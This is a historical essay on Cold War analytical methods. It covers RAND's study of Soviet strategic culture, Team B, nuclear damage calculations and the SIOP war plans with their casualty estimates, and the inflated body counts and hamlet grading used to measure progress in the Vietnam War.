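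RAND had tried early on to find out how Soviet leaders thought. In *The Operational Code of the Politburo* (1951), Nathan Leites, a political scientist in RAND's social science department, studied Lenin's and Stalin's writings to find the rules of conduct behind their decisions. On Leites's reading, a good Bolshevik pushes forward wherever the enemy gives way, retreats without shame before superior strength, and never stakes the revolution on a gamble. This opponent differs from Wohlstetter's planner, who calculates the odds of a surprise attack as a RAND analyst might.

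Khrushchev's behaviour fits the code fairly well. He boasted of missiles he did not have, used the boast to press the West over Berlin, and did not fight when the West held firm. But the code has rules for both advancing and retreating, so it would have fitted many other outcomes. To predict anything, an analyst must also know when Soviet leaders will judge the enemy to be stronger. In 1969 the political scientist Alexander George recast Leites's work as a set of questions to ask about any leader, such as how much control he thinks he has over events and how he regards risk.

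Lambeth recalls in *How to Think About Soviet Military Doctrine* that for most of two decades Soviet doctrine was the "esoteric preoccupation" of a small group of specialists. Interest grew in the 1970s, when the United States began to plan limited nuclear strikes. Planners hoped that both sides would stop before destroying each other's cities, which depended on the Soviet Union recognising the limits, as Schelling's players had recognised an equal split.

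In *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, a RAND report, Snyder (1977) argued that Soviet strategists might not think about nuclear war as Americans did. He introduced the term "strategic culture" for the ideas, emotional responses and habits concerning nuclear strategy that a country's strategists share. He traced a distinctly Soviet approach to the country's history, institutions and politics, and found that American ideas of mutual restraint conflicted with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs. But he cautioned that the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, that beliefs could change, and that in a crisis the pressures of the moment might outweigh doctrine.

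Ken Booth, a British scholar of strategy, argued more broadly in *Strategy and Ethnocentrism* (1979) that strategists mistake their own society's way of thinking for rationality itself, and so misread foreign governments that behave differently and fail to see how threatening their own forces look from abroad. In *Strategic culture as context*, Colin Gray, who also wrote on American "national style", recalls that the early researchers were looking for "a more Russian, and Soviet, USSR" than the one in strategic theory.

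Studying the opponent more closely led analysts to different policies. Booth worried about exaggerated threats. Gray thought the Soviet military took the idea of winning a nuclear war seriously, and he and Keith Payne argued in "Victory Is Possible" (1980) that the United States should plan to win one too.

### Explaining too much

Cultural explanations are easy to find once the outcome is known. A long history of invasion from the west can explain why the Soviet Union built hundreds of missiles aimed at Europe. It can also explain why the Soviet Union had only four ICBMs in 1961, if Russians worry most about their neighbours, and why it had a thousand in 1969, if they never feel safe. A cultural claim is useful for forecasting only if it rules something out. Snyder's did, since it implied that Soviet commanders would probably ignore any limits the United States tried to set in a nuclear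 war, but it was never tested because no such war took place.

The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston raised a related doubt in an abstract reproduced by the Rising Powers Initiative. He suggested that very different societies may share the same hard-headed view of power, so a strategic culture may affect what a state does without being unique to it. Snyder had by then grown more cautious too. In a 1990 essay subtitled "Caveat Emptor", he advised scholars to turn to culture only after explanations based on a state's circumstances had failed.

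The most consequential use of the idea of mirror imaging came in 1976. Wohlstetter and others had accused the CIA of underestimating Soviet forces, and its director, George H. W. Bush, allowed outside experts to reinterpret the secret evidence. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the group that examined Soviet objectives, usually called Team B. Its members argued that the official estimates were wrong because CIA analysts had counted weapons and then assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. They believed Russian history and Soviet doctrine pointed to a drive for superiority and an intention to win a nuclear war.

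Team B had some grounds for complaint, since the estimates of the 1960s had been too low, but its own forecasts were too high. Anne Cahn and John Prados, who reviewed the report in 1993 after its release, noted that it predicted perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the Soviet Union had 235. Team B also found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new way to detect submarines without sound, yet suggested that it might have deployed one anyway. The Air Force had reasoned similarly about missing launch sites in 1960. Team B's members no longer assumed that the Soviets thought like Americans, but they kept the worst-case assumption.

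### What Soviet officers said

As the Soviet Union collapsed, American researchers began to interview the people they had been modelling. John Hines, Ellis Mishulovich and John Shull interviewed senior officers, military analysts and weapons designers for *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), a study written for the Pentagon. They concluded that American analysts had tended to overestimate Soviet aggressiveness and underestimate how far nuclear weapons deterred the Soviet leadership.

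One general described a 1972 exercise at which the leaders heard that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of the country's industry. When Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor, had to press a button to launch a practice missile, he trembled and asked the defence minister whether it was really only an exercise. This account is hard to reconcile with the view that Soviet leaders considered 20 million deaths acceptable.

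The officers had nevertheless prepared to fight. They described plans to strike first if they became convinced that an American attack was about to begin, and a later shift towards launching once enemy missiles were on their way. Team B was therefore right that the Soviet military did not simply accept American ideas about deterrence, but wrong to infer from the preparations that Soviet leaders expected to win. Officers may order the same missiles whether they fear attack or hope for victory, so an analyst cannot determine their motive by counting missiles.

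These are recollections, some from men with reason to present themselves as moderate, and they cover a later period than the missile gap. Some of the testimony is harder to dismiss as self-serving. Several witnesses said that the defence industry had used its political influence to build more weapons than the armed forces asked for, including some they did not want. Wohlstetter, Leites and Team B had each modelled the Soviet Union as a single decision-maker choosing weapons for a purpose, which left no room for weapons built to keep factories busy.

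## Nuclear damage calculations and the secrecy of the war plans

American planners could estimate what a warhead would do to a Soviet airfield without knowing Soviet intentions. They had data from nuclear tests and missile trials, so this part of nuclear strategy came closest to ordinary engineering. Yet their first joint war plan assigned an average of two or three weapons to each target, left fire damage out of its calculations, and would have killed hundreds of millions of people. Because the plan was secret, few officials outside the planning staff could check the calculations.

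### One warhead and one target

The calculation starts with two distances. The lethal radius, *R*, is the greatest distance from the explosion at which the target is still destroyed. The circular error probable, or CEP, measures accuracy: half the warheads land within one CEP of the aiming point. *Notes on Firing Theory*, a text from the Naval Postgraduate School, gives the chance that a warhead destroys its target as

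*P* = 1 − 0.5<sup>(*R*/CEP)²</sup>.

The formula assumes that misses scatter evenly in all directions and follow a bell curve. Half the warheads then land more than one CEP from the target, and one in sixteen lands more than two CEPs away. A warhead fails only if it lands farther than *R* from the target.

If *R* and the CEP are both 3,000 feet, the chance of success is 1 − 0.5, or 50 per cent. Halving the CEP to 1,500 feet raises the exponent from 1 to 4 and the chance to 1 − 0.5<sup>4</sup>, about 94 per cent. Doubling *R* would have the same effect, but it would take a bomb eight times as powerful, because the radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of explosive power.

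Planners also had to estimate the chance that the warhead would reach the target and explode. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) defines a missile's reliability as the product of four probabilities: that it is ready, that it launches, that it reaches the target area and that its warhead explodes. Planners then allowed for enemy attacks on the missile before launch and for enemy defences. If a missile has a 90 per cent chance of surviving until launch, an 80 per cent chance of working, a 90 per cent chance of getting past the defences and a 94 per cent chance of destroying the target if its warhead explodes there, its overall chance of destroying the target is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.94, or 61 per cent. The planners called this figure "damage expectancy".

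Two such missiles destroy the target 85 per cent of the time and three do so 94 per cent of the time, so a planner with orders to reach 90 per cent assigns three. In February 1961 Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research, told McNamara that lowering the required probability from 90 to 70 per cent would halve the forces needed and raising it to 99 per cent would double them, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents. The formula gives about the same results. For example, going from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the permitted chance of failure from a tenth to a tenth of a tenth, which takes twice as many weapons.

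This arithmetic assumes that the weapons fail independently. If all three warheads share a design fault, they may all fail together, and a fourth with the same fault will not help. *Notes on Firing Theory* also warns that analysts have used the accuracy formula where it fits poorly, for example when warheads tend to fall long or short rather than to the side. The inputs are also uncertain. *Probability Distributions for Weapon System Effectiveness*, a paper from the Livermore weapons laboratory, treats the lethal radius and the CEP as ranges, so the result is a range too. In the example above, a CEP between 1,500 and 3,000 feet would put the warhead's chance of destroying the target between 50 and 94 per cent.

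### Numbers settled by committee

Flight tests can give reasonable estimates of accuracy and reliability, but they reveal much less about how many bombers will get through defences that nobody has located. The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, which wrote the nuclear war plans at SAC's headquarters in Nebraska, settled such questions in committee. When the members disagreed, the staff's director, General Thomas Power, decided. He also commanded SAC, which had its own representative on the committee. The table shows some of the disputes over SIOP-63, the second version of the plan.

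| Factor | Positions | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Missile warheads that fail to explode | Working committee 2.7%, SAC 5% | 2.7% |
| Bombs that fail to explode | Most members 2%, SAC and its allies 5% | 5% |
| CEP of certain all-weather aircraft | From 600 to 3,000 feet | Each command's own figure |
| Aircraft lost to unknown defences | Atlantic and Pacific commands none, SAC 1% per 100 nautical miles | 1% per 200 nautical miles, up to 10% |
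| Low-flying aircraft lost to unknown hazards | Most members none, SAC 1% per 100 nautical miles | None |

The dispute over aircraft accuracy could matter a great deal. Against a target with a lethal radius of 3,000 feet, increasing the CEP from 600 to 3,000 feet reduces the chance of success from almost certain to even. Power admitted that nobody could prove anything either way about the loss of accuracy in darkness and bad weather, and he thought it better to err on the side of pessimism.

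Any one pessimistic guess is sensible for a commander who fears failure, but the guesses multiply. If a planner lowers five factors from 95 to 90 per cent each, the weapon's chance of success falls from 77 to 59 per cent, and a target that needed two weapons now needs three. Admiral Roy Johnson, Power's deputy from 1962, later said that overkill had served SAC's prestige and budget. (He was a Navy man, and the Navy was competing for the same money.)

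### Fire

The lethal radius in these calculations was based only on blast. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden, a historian at Stanford, asked why planners had ignored fire, although nuclear explosions reliably start fires over large areas. Burr's *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (2004) summarises her argument and adds declassified documents. In Eden's main example, a 300-kiloton bomb explodes above the Pentagon on a clear day. Within tens of minutes, fire covers 40 to 65 square miles, a much larger area than the blast destroys.

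Eden conservatively estimates that fire would double the damage. If that means doubling the area of destruction, (*R*/CEP)² also doubles, and a weapon's chance of success would rise from 50 per cent to 75 per cent. The planner would then need two weapons instead of four to reach 90 per cent. This applies to cities and factories but hardly to runways or buried missiles, which do not burn.

Eden traces the omission to how the Air Force built up its knowledge. Its specialists studied bomb damage from the Second World War, created a numerical scale of how well structures resist blast, and refined it through nuclear tests. For a famous test in March 1953, engineers made a house highly fire-resistant so that they could measure the blast properly. The specialists improved their blast estimates with each test but learned little about fire, so it continued to seem unpredictable.

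As early as 1952, Brodie, Hitch and the physicist Ernst Plesset told the Air Force that a five-megaton bomb on a city would probably cause a firestorm reaching four miles out. When senior officials raised the issue of firestorms in 1960, the planning staff replied in a June 1961 study that they "may or may not occur". In 1983 the physicists Harold Brode and Richard Small argued that analysts could predict fire damage as reliably as blast damage. Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the staff's deputy director, explained that "fire is gravy" when he cancelled further work in the early 1990s.

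Not everyone blames the planners. In *Whole World on Fire*, his Physics Today review of Eden's book, Zimmerman saw no conspiracy and pointed out that reliable methods for calculating mass fires did not exist before the 1980s. A 1979 congressional study, reproduced by Atomic Archive, also found no basis for estimating the probability of such fires. But a specialist who had spent decades on blast effects largely sided with Eden. In *Book Review on Fire*, a letter to Physics Today, he wrote that the early plans might have been different if researchers had put as much effort into fire as into blast.

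Zimmerman's defence of leaving out fire damage works better for planning attacks than for estimating deaths. A commander who must be sure of destroying a factory has good reason not to count on an uncertain fire. But government analysts also used blast calculations to estimate deaths, and leaving out fire made those estimates too low. Burr (2023) describes a 1969 study, prepared for arms control talks, that acknowledged underestimating deaths for this reason.

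### Smoke and climate

In 1983 a group of scientists that included the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the Earth, which they called nuclear winter. The government's own scientists had reached similar results. Portside (2024) reports that scientists at Livermore predicted in an internal 1983 study that a full-scale war would cut the light reaching the ground in the Northern Hemisphere by 90 per cent or more and cool the continents by as much as 30°C. Unredacted's *Weekend Read Documents from the Origin of Nuclear Winter Theory* (2022), a post on the National Security Archive's blog, introduces the government's papers on nuclear winter.

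The war planners of 1960 did not calculate fires, so they had no estimate of smoke. They can hardly be blamed for missing its effect on the climate, which nobody had yet worked out. The size of the cooling remains in dispute, and some models from later in the 1980s showed much milder cooling. Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich conclude in *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use* that even the physical effects of nuclear weapons remain very uncertain after decades of expensive research. If the cooling is severe, a country could ruin its own harvests by launching a first strike, even if its enemy never fired back.

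### How much was enough

In the 1960s McNamara's office used damage calculations to decide how large the American nuclear force should be. Its standard was assured destruction, the ability to destroy set shares of the Soviet population and industry after absorbing a first strike. Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith explained the reasoning in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The table gives their estimates of the damage from retaliation with one-megaton warheads, assuming a Soviet population of 247 million.

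| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% |

McNamara's threshold was destroying 20 to 25 per cent of the population and 50 per cent of industry. The population condition would take 200 to 300 warheads to meet. The industrial condition would take fewer than 100, so it made no practical difference.

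Enthoven and Smith stressed diminishing returns. Going from 400 warheads to 800 destroys only one more percentage point of industry, which is a good reason to stop near 400 if industry is what matters. But the same step kills another 22 million people, so the death figures have no such obvious stopping point. The table also does not show how many deaths would deter Soviet leaders. In a passage quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, Enthoven and Smith call the threshold a "judgment" that McNamara reached and that the president and Congress accepted.

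Some evidence suggests that McNamara chose the damage threshold to fit forces he had already decided to buy. Arms Control Wonk (2011) gives his first version as 25 to 30 per cent of the population and two-thirds of industry. He later lowered both figures, but the planned force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles stayed the same. The same post quotes McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, who wrote that McNamara picked 1,000 because Congress would find it large enough, and could not have shown that it was strategically necessary. The Air Force wanted between 2,400 and 10,000 missiles.

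The table counts only warheads that arrive, which is a sound reason for part of the gap between 400 warheads and the much larger American arsenal. If half the force survives a first strike, 80 per cent of the survivors work and 80 per cent of those get past the defences, the country needs 1,250 warheads to deliver 400. McNamara's memorandum on strategic forces for fiscal years 1967 to 1971, *Recommended FY67-71 SRF*, also examined whether the force would be adequate against a larger Soviet threat than analysts expected. These allowances could justify a wide range of force sizes, so the calculation did not single out 1,000 missiles. It was used mainly to argue against building more than that number.

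McNamara had already used an estimate of deaths in a similar way in 1962. According to Burr, he advised Kennedy against an Air Force proposal for a first-strike capability because about 100 Soviet missiles would survive an American first strike and could kill roughly 50 million Americans.

McNamara published the assured destruction figures in his annual statements to Congress, and people debated them at the time. The figures guided what the Pentagon bought, but the plan for using the weapons was a separate document that hardly anyone saw.

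### SIOP-62

In the late 1950s several American commands with nuclear weapons made their own plans, often aimed at the same targets. President Eisenhower wanted one coordinated plan, but with limits. In November 1958 he was briefed on a study of a retaliatory attack that would hit every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people. He objected that there was a limit to the devastation human beings could endure, and ordered a comparison of different sets of targets.

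The Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret panel that estimated the results of nuclear war for the president, compared attacks on cities, attacks on military targets and an "optimum mix" of the two. It concluded that only the mix would allow the United States to "prevail". George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who was Eisenhower's science adviser, wrote that prevailing meant killing more than a third of the Soviet population. He privately found this appalling. Eisenhower was troubled too, but in February 1960 he let the Joint Chiefs use the study as the basis for planning.

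That August he approved the new planning staff under Power. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, had argued that the Joint Chiefs should keep direct control. One argument for SAC was that it had powerful computers, but in October a Navy investigation found that computers did less than 5 per cent of its targeting work.

The staff finished SIOP-62 in about four months. The National Security Archive gives the totals as of April 1961, when the plan took effect.

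| | Alert force | Full force |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1,706 | 3,240 |
| Aiming points | 725 | 1,060 |
| Weapons per aiming point | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Aiming points in urban-industrial areas | 130 | 151 |

High required probabilities explain much of this. The Joint Chiefs had asked for a 90 per cent chance of severe damage to nuclear targets and at least a 75 per cent chance that the necessary weapons would arrive. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) reports that the staff's plan averaged an 85 per cent chance of arrival. Burke complained that it sought 97 per cent for 202 aiming points.

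The staff also defined damage very strictly. When McNamara visited in February 1961, he asked how many weapons the plan would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The answer was three 80-kiloton weapons, though a single 22-kiloton bomb had destroyed Nagasaki. Burke noted that some buildings in Hiroshima that were beyond use or repair would not have met the staff's standard. He also pointed out that the staff counted no damage from a weapon that missed its target, although it would "kill a lot of Russians and Chinese".

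The plan used the same list of targets whether the United States struck first or retaliated, so in a retaliatory attack many bombs would have fallen on airfields that the Soviet bombers had already left. It also called for attacking China even if China was not in the war. Fred Kaplan's history of the nuclear strategists, drawing on interviews, describes a briefing at which General David Shoup, commandant of the Marine Corps, asked whether the planners could leave China out. Power reportedly hoped nobody would think of doing that, because it would "really screw up the plan". Shoup replied that a plan that killed millions of Chinese when it wasn't their war was not a good plan.

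All this destruction would not have protected the United States. The Joint Chiefs estimated in a June 1961 report that an American attack launched just before an expected Soviet one would severely damage only 42 per cent of the Soviet strategic attack forces, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). The high percentages in the plan applied only to targets that planners had found and chosen to attack. In the autumn of 1960, planners could not target Soviet missile bases because they did not know where the bases were.

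### Kistiakowsky's review

In November 1960 Kistiakowsky went to Nebraska with two assistants to examine the plan. Power cooperated only because Eisenhower had signed a letter giving his adviser about as much authority as the secretary of defense. Kistiakowsky reported that the plan was the best anyone could expect in the time available and that it should go into effect. But he thought the damage standards led to "unnecessary and undesirable overkill" and inflated the number of weapons the country seemed to need. He criticised the staff for leaving fire and fallout out of the damage calculations. An attack by the alert force alone looked so destructive to him that he doubted a first strike needed the rest of the force.

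Eisenhower, with two months left in office, told an aide that the briefing had frightened the devil out of him. Thomas Gates, the defense secretary, sent the review to the Joint Chiefs on 20 January 1961, his last day, and SIOP-62 took effect on 1 April.

Several commanders had independently reached similar conclusions. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, warned that fallout from so many weapons could endanger his own side. Power thought Kistiakowsky had not fully understood the staff's procedures, and in June he told the Joint Chiefs that the staff had improved its methods. Representatives of the Atlantic and Pacific commands disagreed, writing that the methods were essentially the same as before.

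McNamara got part of what he wanted in SIOP-63, which took effect in August 1962. It offered five attack options, some of which were meant to spare cities, and it allowed the president to leave out China or other countries. But the forces committed to it had 3,419 weapons, more than those in SIOP-62, and one insider later called the options "five choices for massive retaliation". Predicted fallout still exceeded the Joint Chiefs' limits for friendly and neutral countries in some cases, even though the calculation left out Soviet explosions. SAC's historians wrote that the communications a president would need to choose among the options would probably not survive an attack.

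### Ellsberg's question

In the spring of 1961, Ellsberg was a consultant to the Pentagon. Air Force planners he knew were convinced that nobody had ever calculated how many people the war plan would kill. Democracy Now! quotes him saying they had exact figures for targets and planes, but "not victims." He therefore drafted a question for the Joint Chiefs about deaths in the Soviet Union and China, and a White House aide sent it in Kennedy's name. Ellsberg (2009) explains in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* that he expected the Chiefs either to admit they had no figure or to improvise one that was obviously too low. Either answer would have made it easier for McNamara to change the plan.

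The Joint Chiefs answered promptly with a graph showing deaths rising from 275 million immediately to 325 million after six months. When Ellsberg then asked about the rest of the world, they added about 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe, perhaps 100 million in Western Europe depending on the wind, and at least 100 million in neighbouring countries such as Finland and India.

The table compares his figures with those in the Joint Chiefs' report of June 1961 and those that Kaplan found in Navy papers.

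| Source | Countries counted | Alert force | Full force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs | Soviet Union | 80 million | 108 million |
| Joint Chiefs | China | — | 104 million |
| Kaplan | Soviet Union and China | 175 million | 285 million |
| Ellsberg | Soviet Union and China | — | 275 to 325 million |
| Ellsberg | All countries | — | about 600 million |

The total of 600 million depends on Ellsberg's memory, because Burr reports that nobody has found the document. The other estimates make it believable, though they vary considerably. For the Soviet Union and China together, the Joint Chiefs' June report comes to 212 million, about a quarter less than the lower of Ellsberg's figures. Some of the difference may come from counting later deaths from injuries and fallout. The June report also contains an error. It gives Soviet deaths as 54 per cent of the population, but 108 million out of 217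 million is 50 per cent. Like Kahn's recovery times, these numbers are useful for judging scale but less precise than they look.

The Net Evaluation Subcommittee had estimated the deaths from a nuclear war every year since 1957, so Ellsberg's friends were also wrong to think that no one had. The subcommittee's 1958 report estimated that an American retaliatory attack would kill 196 million people in the communist countries within 30 days. But the Center for Public Integrity notes that the government long kept even the subcommittee's existence secret. Officers could therefore spend their careers on the war plan without learning that another part of the government had estimated how many people it would kill.

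### Legitimate secrecy and its other uses

Some of the secrecy was justified. The plan contained the bombers' routes, timing and tactics, and a Soviet commander who knew these could have shot down more of them and exploited known weaknesses in American forces. A writer quoted in the Arms Control Association's review of Ellsberg's 2017 book argues that no sensible nation would publish such a strategy or let the people carrying it out discuss it.

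Hiding the expected deaths is much harder to justify on military grounds. A national total would not have helped Soviet leaders defend any of their cities. Deterrence depends on the enemy expecting terrible losses, which is why McNamara could publish his assured destruction figures. The American government may have had diplomatic reasons for silence, since it would not have wanted to tell Finland that fallout from American bombs would wipe it out. But American officials also needed to know this when they judged the plan.

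SAC's planners guarded the SIOP from other Americans as well. They and the Joint Chiefs used a special classification category, Extremely Sensitive Information, and according to the National Security Archive, no civilian official may ever have seen the plan itself. In August 1961 the Navy sent the planning staff the results of its own war game of SIOP-62. Power called the game's assumptions unrealistic and complained that civilian organisations had taken part and might have compromised the plan, though the Navy was confident that they had not. Power then stopped his own staff's war games between opposing teams and had the data destroyed. The Joint Chiefs barred civilian contractors from future games of current war plans.

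Power may have sincerely feared a leak, since the game did involve American weaknesses and tactics. But destroying his own staff's data could not undo the Navy's disclosures. When a new war-gaming group under the Joint Chiefs asked for the material that November, none was left. The episode resembles an earlier one that Captain John Morse, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, described in 1957. He said a Pentagon study had found that planners could use smaller weapons if they counted all the effects of an explosion, and that the Pentagon "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed every copy.

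Officials also kept information about the war plans secret after any military need had passed. In 1981 the Navy opened Burke's papers, and Kaplan and the historian David Rosenberg took notes on them before the Navy reclassified them. Later reviewers deleted the words "Sino-Soviet Bloc" from documents about the plan, although it was no longer a secret that the United States had targeted China and the Soviet Union. They also withheld information from one document that they had already released in another.

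### What changed when outsiders saw the plans

In 1983 Kaplan and Rosenberg separately published the first detailed public accounts of how the SIOP came about. Their work had no obvious effect on the targeting, which presidents had been trying to change for years. Nixon ordered smaller attack options in 1974, and Carter and Reagan later demanded fewer civilian deaths, but Burr finds that the planners' options still required large numbers of weapons into the 1980s. A president could issue guidance, but the staff in Nebraska turned it into targets and weapons, and few people in Washington could tell whether the resulting plans followed the guidance.

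The largest change came around 1990. In *The Bomb* (2020), Kaplan describes how Franklin Miller, a civilian official under Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, gained access to the plan's details and compared them with the guidance. His team found hundreds of weapons aimed at Moscow and its surroundings. SIOP-63 had assigned about 80 to the same area, according to Burr. By removing duplication, the review greatly reduced the number of weapons the plan seemed to require.

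The end of the Cold War makes it hard to say how much of the reduction was due to outside scrutiny. Eastern Europe was leaving the Soviet bloc, so planners would have lost many targets anyway, and political leaders wanted smaller arsenals. But the duplication around Moscow had nothing to do with Eastern Europe, and it had survived three decades of complaints from people who could not see the details of the plans.

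Outsiders can now estimate some of the damage from a nuclear war themselves. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, built a simulation for its *US Nuclear War Plan Report* that combines data on weapons, targets, weather and the Russian population. The simulation showed that even precise attacks on Russian nuclear forces would kill many civilians through fallout. Burr writes that almost all official damage estimates from the 1980s onwards are unavailable, and that it is unclear whether the American government still makes them.

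## Measuring progress in the Vietnam War

In Vietnam, unlike in nuclear planning, American analysts had a war against which to check their numbers, and reports from it arrived every day. The United States was helping the government of South Vietnam fight the Viet Cong, communist-led guerrillas in the South, and regular troops from North Vietnam. The war had no front line to show who was advancing, so American commanders needed another measure of progress, and for several years they mainly used the number of enemy dead.

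### The crossover point

General William Westmoreland led the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon. He pursued a strategy of attrition, aiming to remove enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them with recruits from the South and troops from the North. The moment when losses overtook replacements was called the crossover point. After that, the enemy's force would keep shrinking until its leaders had to negotiate or stop fighting.

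Around the end of 1966 Robert Komer, a White House aide, suspected that the United States had reached this point, though he did not sound fully convinced, according to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 b*, a volume of the Defense Department's secret history of the war. *Key Texts From Pentagon's Vietnam Study* records that McNamara had told President Johnson in October 1966 that the enemy seemed able to more than replace its losses.

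In March 1967 Westmoreland asked for more troops, and Enthoven's Systems Analysis office worked out what the extra troops would achieve if the theory was right. MACV and the intelligence agencies agreed that the enemy could replace 3,265 men a week indefinitely. The table gives the office's projections of weekly enemy losses, including prisoners and defectors.

| American force | At the 1966 rate | At the rate of early 1967 |
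|---|---|---|
| Already approved | 2,121 | 3,188 |
| Westmoreland's smaller request | 2,265 | 3,404 |
| Westmoreland's larger request | 2,460 | 3,696 |

At the 1966 rate, none of the three forces came near the crossover point. At the higher rate, the largest force would reduce enemy strength by 431 men a week, and the office calculated that destroying the enemy would take more than ten years. The force in the smaller request would reduce enemy strength by 139 men a week. At that pace, an enemy force of about 280,000, roughly the American intelligence count at the time, would last almost 39 years.

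### From the battlefield to Washington

A body count began with a platoon or company looking for the dead after a fight. Its commander reported a number to his battalion, which passed it up through brigade and division to headquarters in Saigon. Headquarters sent the totals to Washington. The number could grow at any stage. Two units might count the same bodies, or a patrol might guess how many men an artillery barrage had killed in a place it could not reach. Soldiers could report dead civilians as guerrillas. Officers higher up could seldom check the number, and a large one made them look good too. If four levels of command each added 10 per cent, the final figure would be 46 per cent too high (1.1<sup>4</sup>).

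Douglas Kinnard, who commanded artillery in Vietnam and later became a political scientist, overheard a colonel tell a general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general replied that brigade commanders weren't getting harder to find. *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) recounts the exchange.

After leaving the Army, Kinnard sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held command in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, according to War Room, an Army War College publication. About 116 replied, based on the 67 per cent response rate given by the bookseller World of Books. Of these, 61 per cent thought the body count was exaggerated. Kinnard's obituary quotes him as saying "grossly exaggerated", while History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* has the milder "often inflated". One general wrote that many commanders "resorted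 to false reports to prevent their own relief", meaning their dismissal.

These men were looking back on a lost war, and some may have wanted to blame others. But they were admitting to false reporting in their own service, which makes them more credible. Their answers do not show how large the exaggeration was.

Analysts in Washington could not verify enemy losses from commanders' reports. The Systems Analysis office read the reports on 77 operations in 1966, which claimed 9,458 enemy dead and captured, and could connect only 38 per cent of these losses with a described action. Units had not necessarily invented the rest, since many of the reports were vague, but readers could not tell whether they had. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprints the study with the office's other monthly articles on the war.

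Officials knew that the counts were too high, but some were reassured by the belief that the error was fairly consistent, so a rising count still meant rising losses. This is reasonable for judging a trend, but finding the crossover point requires comparing losses with a separate estimate of replacements. In the most favourable projection above, losses exceed replacements by 13 per cent, so overstating losses by 13 per cent would eliminate the margin.

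HistoryNet reports that General Frederick Weyand, commander of the 25th Infantry Division, told an interviewer that he didn't know his division's body count and disliked the whole approach.

### Grading the hamlets

Military operations were supposed to make pacification possible, the effort to bring the countryside under the government's control and win over its people. In January 1967, at McNamara's request, the American mission introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System to track pacification. Every month the American adviser in each district graded its hamlets from A (best) to E. Hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled went into a separate category.

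The adviser's worksheet had six groups of indicators. Three concerned security: the guerrillas' military activity, their political activity, and the hamlet's own defences. The other three covered government administration; health, education and welfare; and the economy. Some definitions were quite exact. For education, a C meant that the hamlet had access to a proper primary school but at least 25 per cent of its children were not enrolled. The B rating required at least 90 per cent enrolment, so a hamlet with 80 per cent enrolled fitted neither.

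Computers in Saigon averaged the results, which could hide large differences between hamlets. A hamlet rated A on half its indicators and E on the other half would get a C, the same as a hamlet rated C on all of them.

The Army hired the Simulmatics Corporation, a private research company, to test the grades. Americans questioned the advisers in forty districts, while Vietnamese students interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968, *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*). The team then used the system's own rules to grade the hamlets from these interviews and compared the results with the advisers' grades. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of grades rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

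| Advisers' grades compared with | All indicators | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades from villagers' interviews | 0.07 | — | — |
| Grades from hamlet chiefs' interviews | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The team's own judgment from both | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was basically sound and measured trends in security reasonably well. The table gives some support to the claim about trends, but calling the system basically sound looks generous. The advisers' overall grades came within one letter of the villagers' in 69 per cent of hamlets, but the team calculated that chance alone would have produced 67 per cent. When the grades differed by more than one letter, the adviser was nearly always more optimistic.

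The better agreement with hamlet chiefs may also overstate the system's accuracy, because 45 per cent of the advisers named village and hamlet chiefs among their sources. To some extent the team was comparing the chiefs with themselves. On the other hand, the interviewers could not safely visit any E or Viet Cong hamlets. Leaving out the worst cases tends to lower a correlation, so these figures may understate how well the system distinguished very good hamlets from very bad ones.

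More than half of the advisers had no language training, and some had to grade over eighty hamlets. An adviser's average grade for his district agreed with the team's in 14 of 16 cases when he could speak some Vietnamese, and in 6 of 12 when he could not.

The team found no sign that advisers deliberately inflated their grades. Province-level officers said they did not judge an adviser by his hamlets' scores, and only two advisers in forty reported pressure from Vietnamese officials.

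### Interviewing the Viet Cong

In 1964 the Pentagon asked RAND why the Viet Cong fought, which could not be learned from any of these counts. *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale in 1964* (Donnell, Pauker and Zasloff, 1965), the first report of the resulting project, drew on interviews with 145 prisoners, defectors and suspects. The older fighters had fought the French and saw the new war as a continuation of that struggle for independence. Younger men had joined for reasons that included anger at injustice in their villages, poor prospects under the government and a wish to avoid its draft. Living conditions were miserable, but morale seemed to be rising. Most interviewees expected a long war that would end with the gradual exhaustion of the other side.

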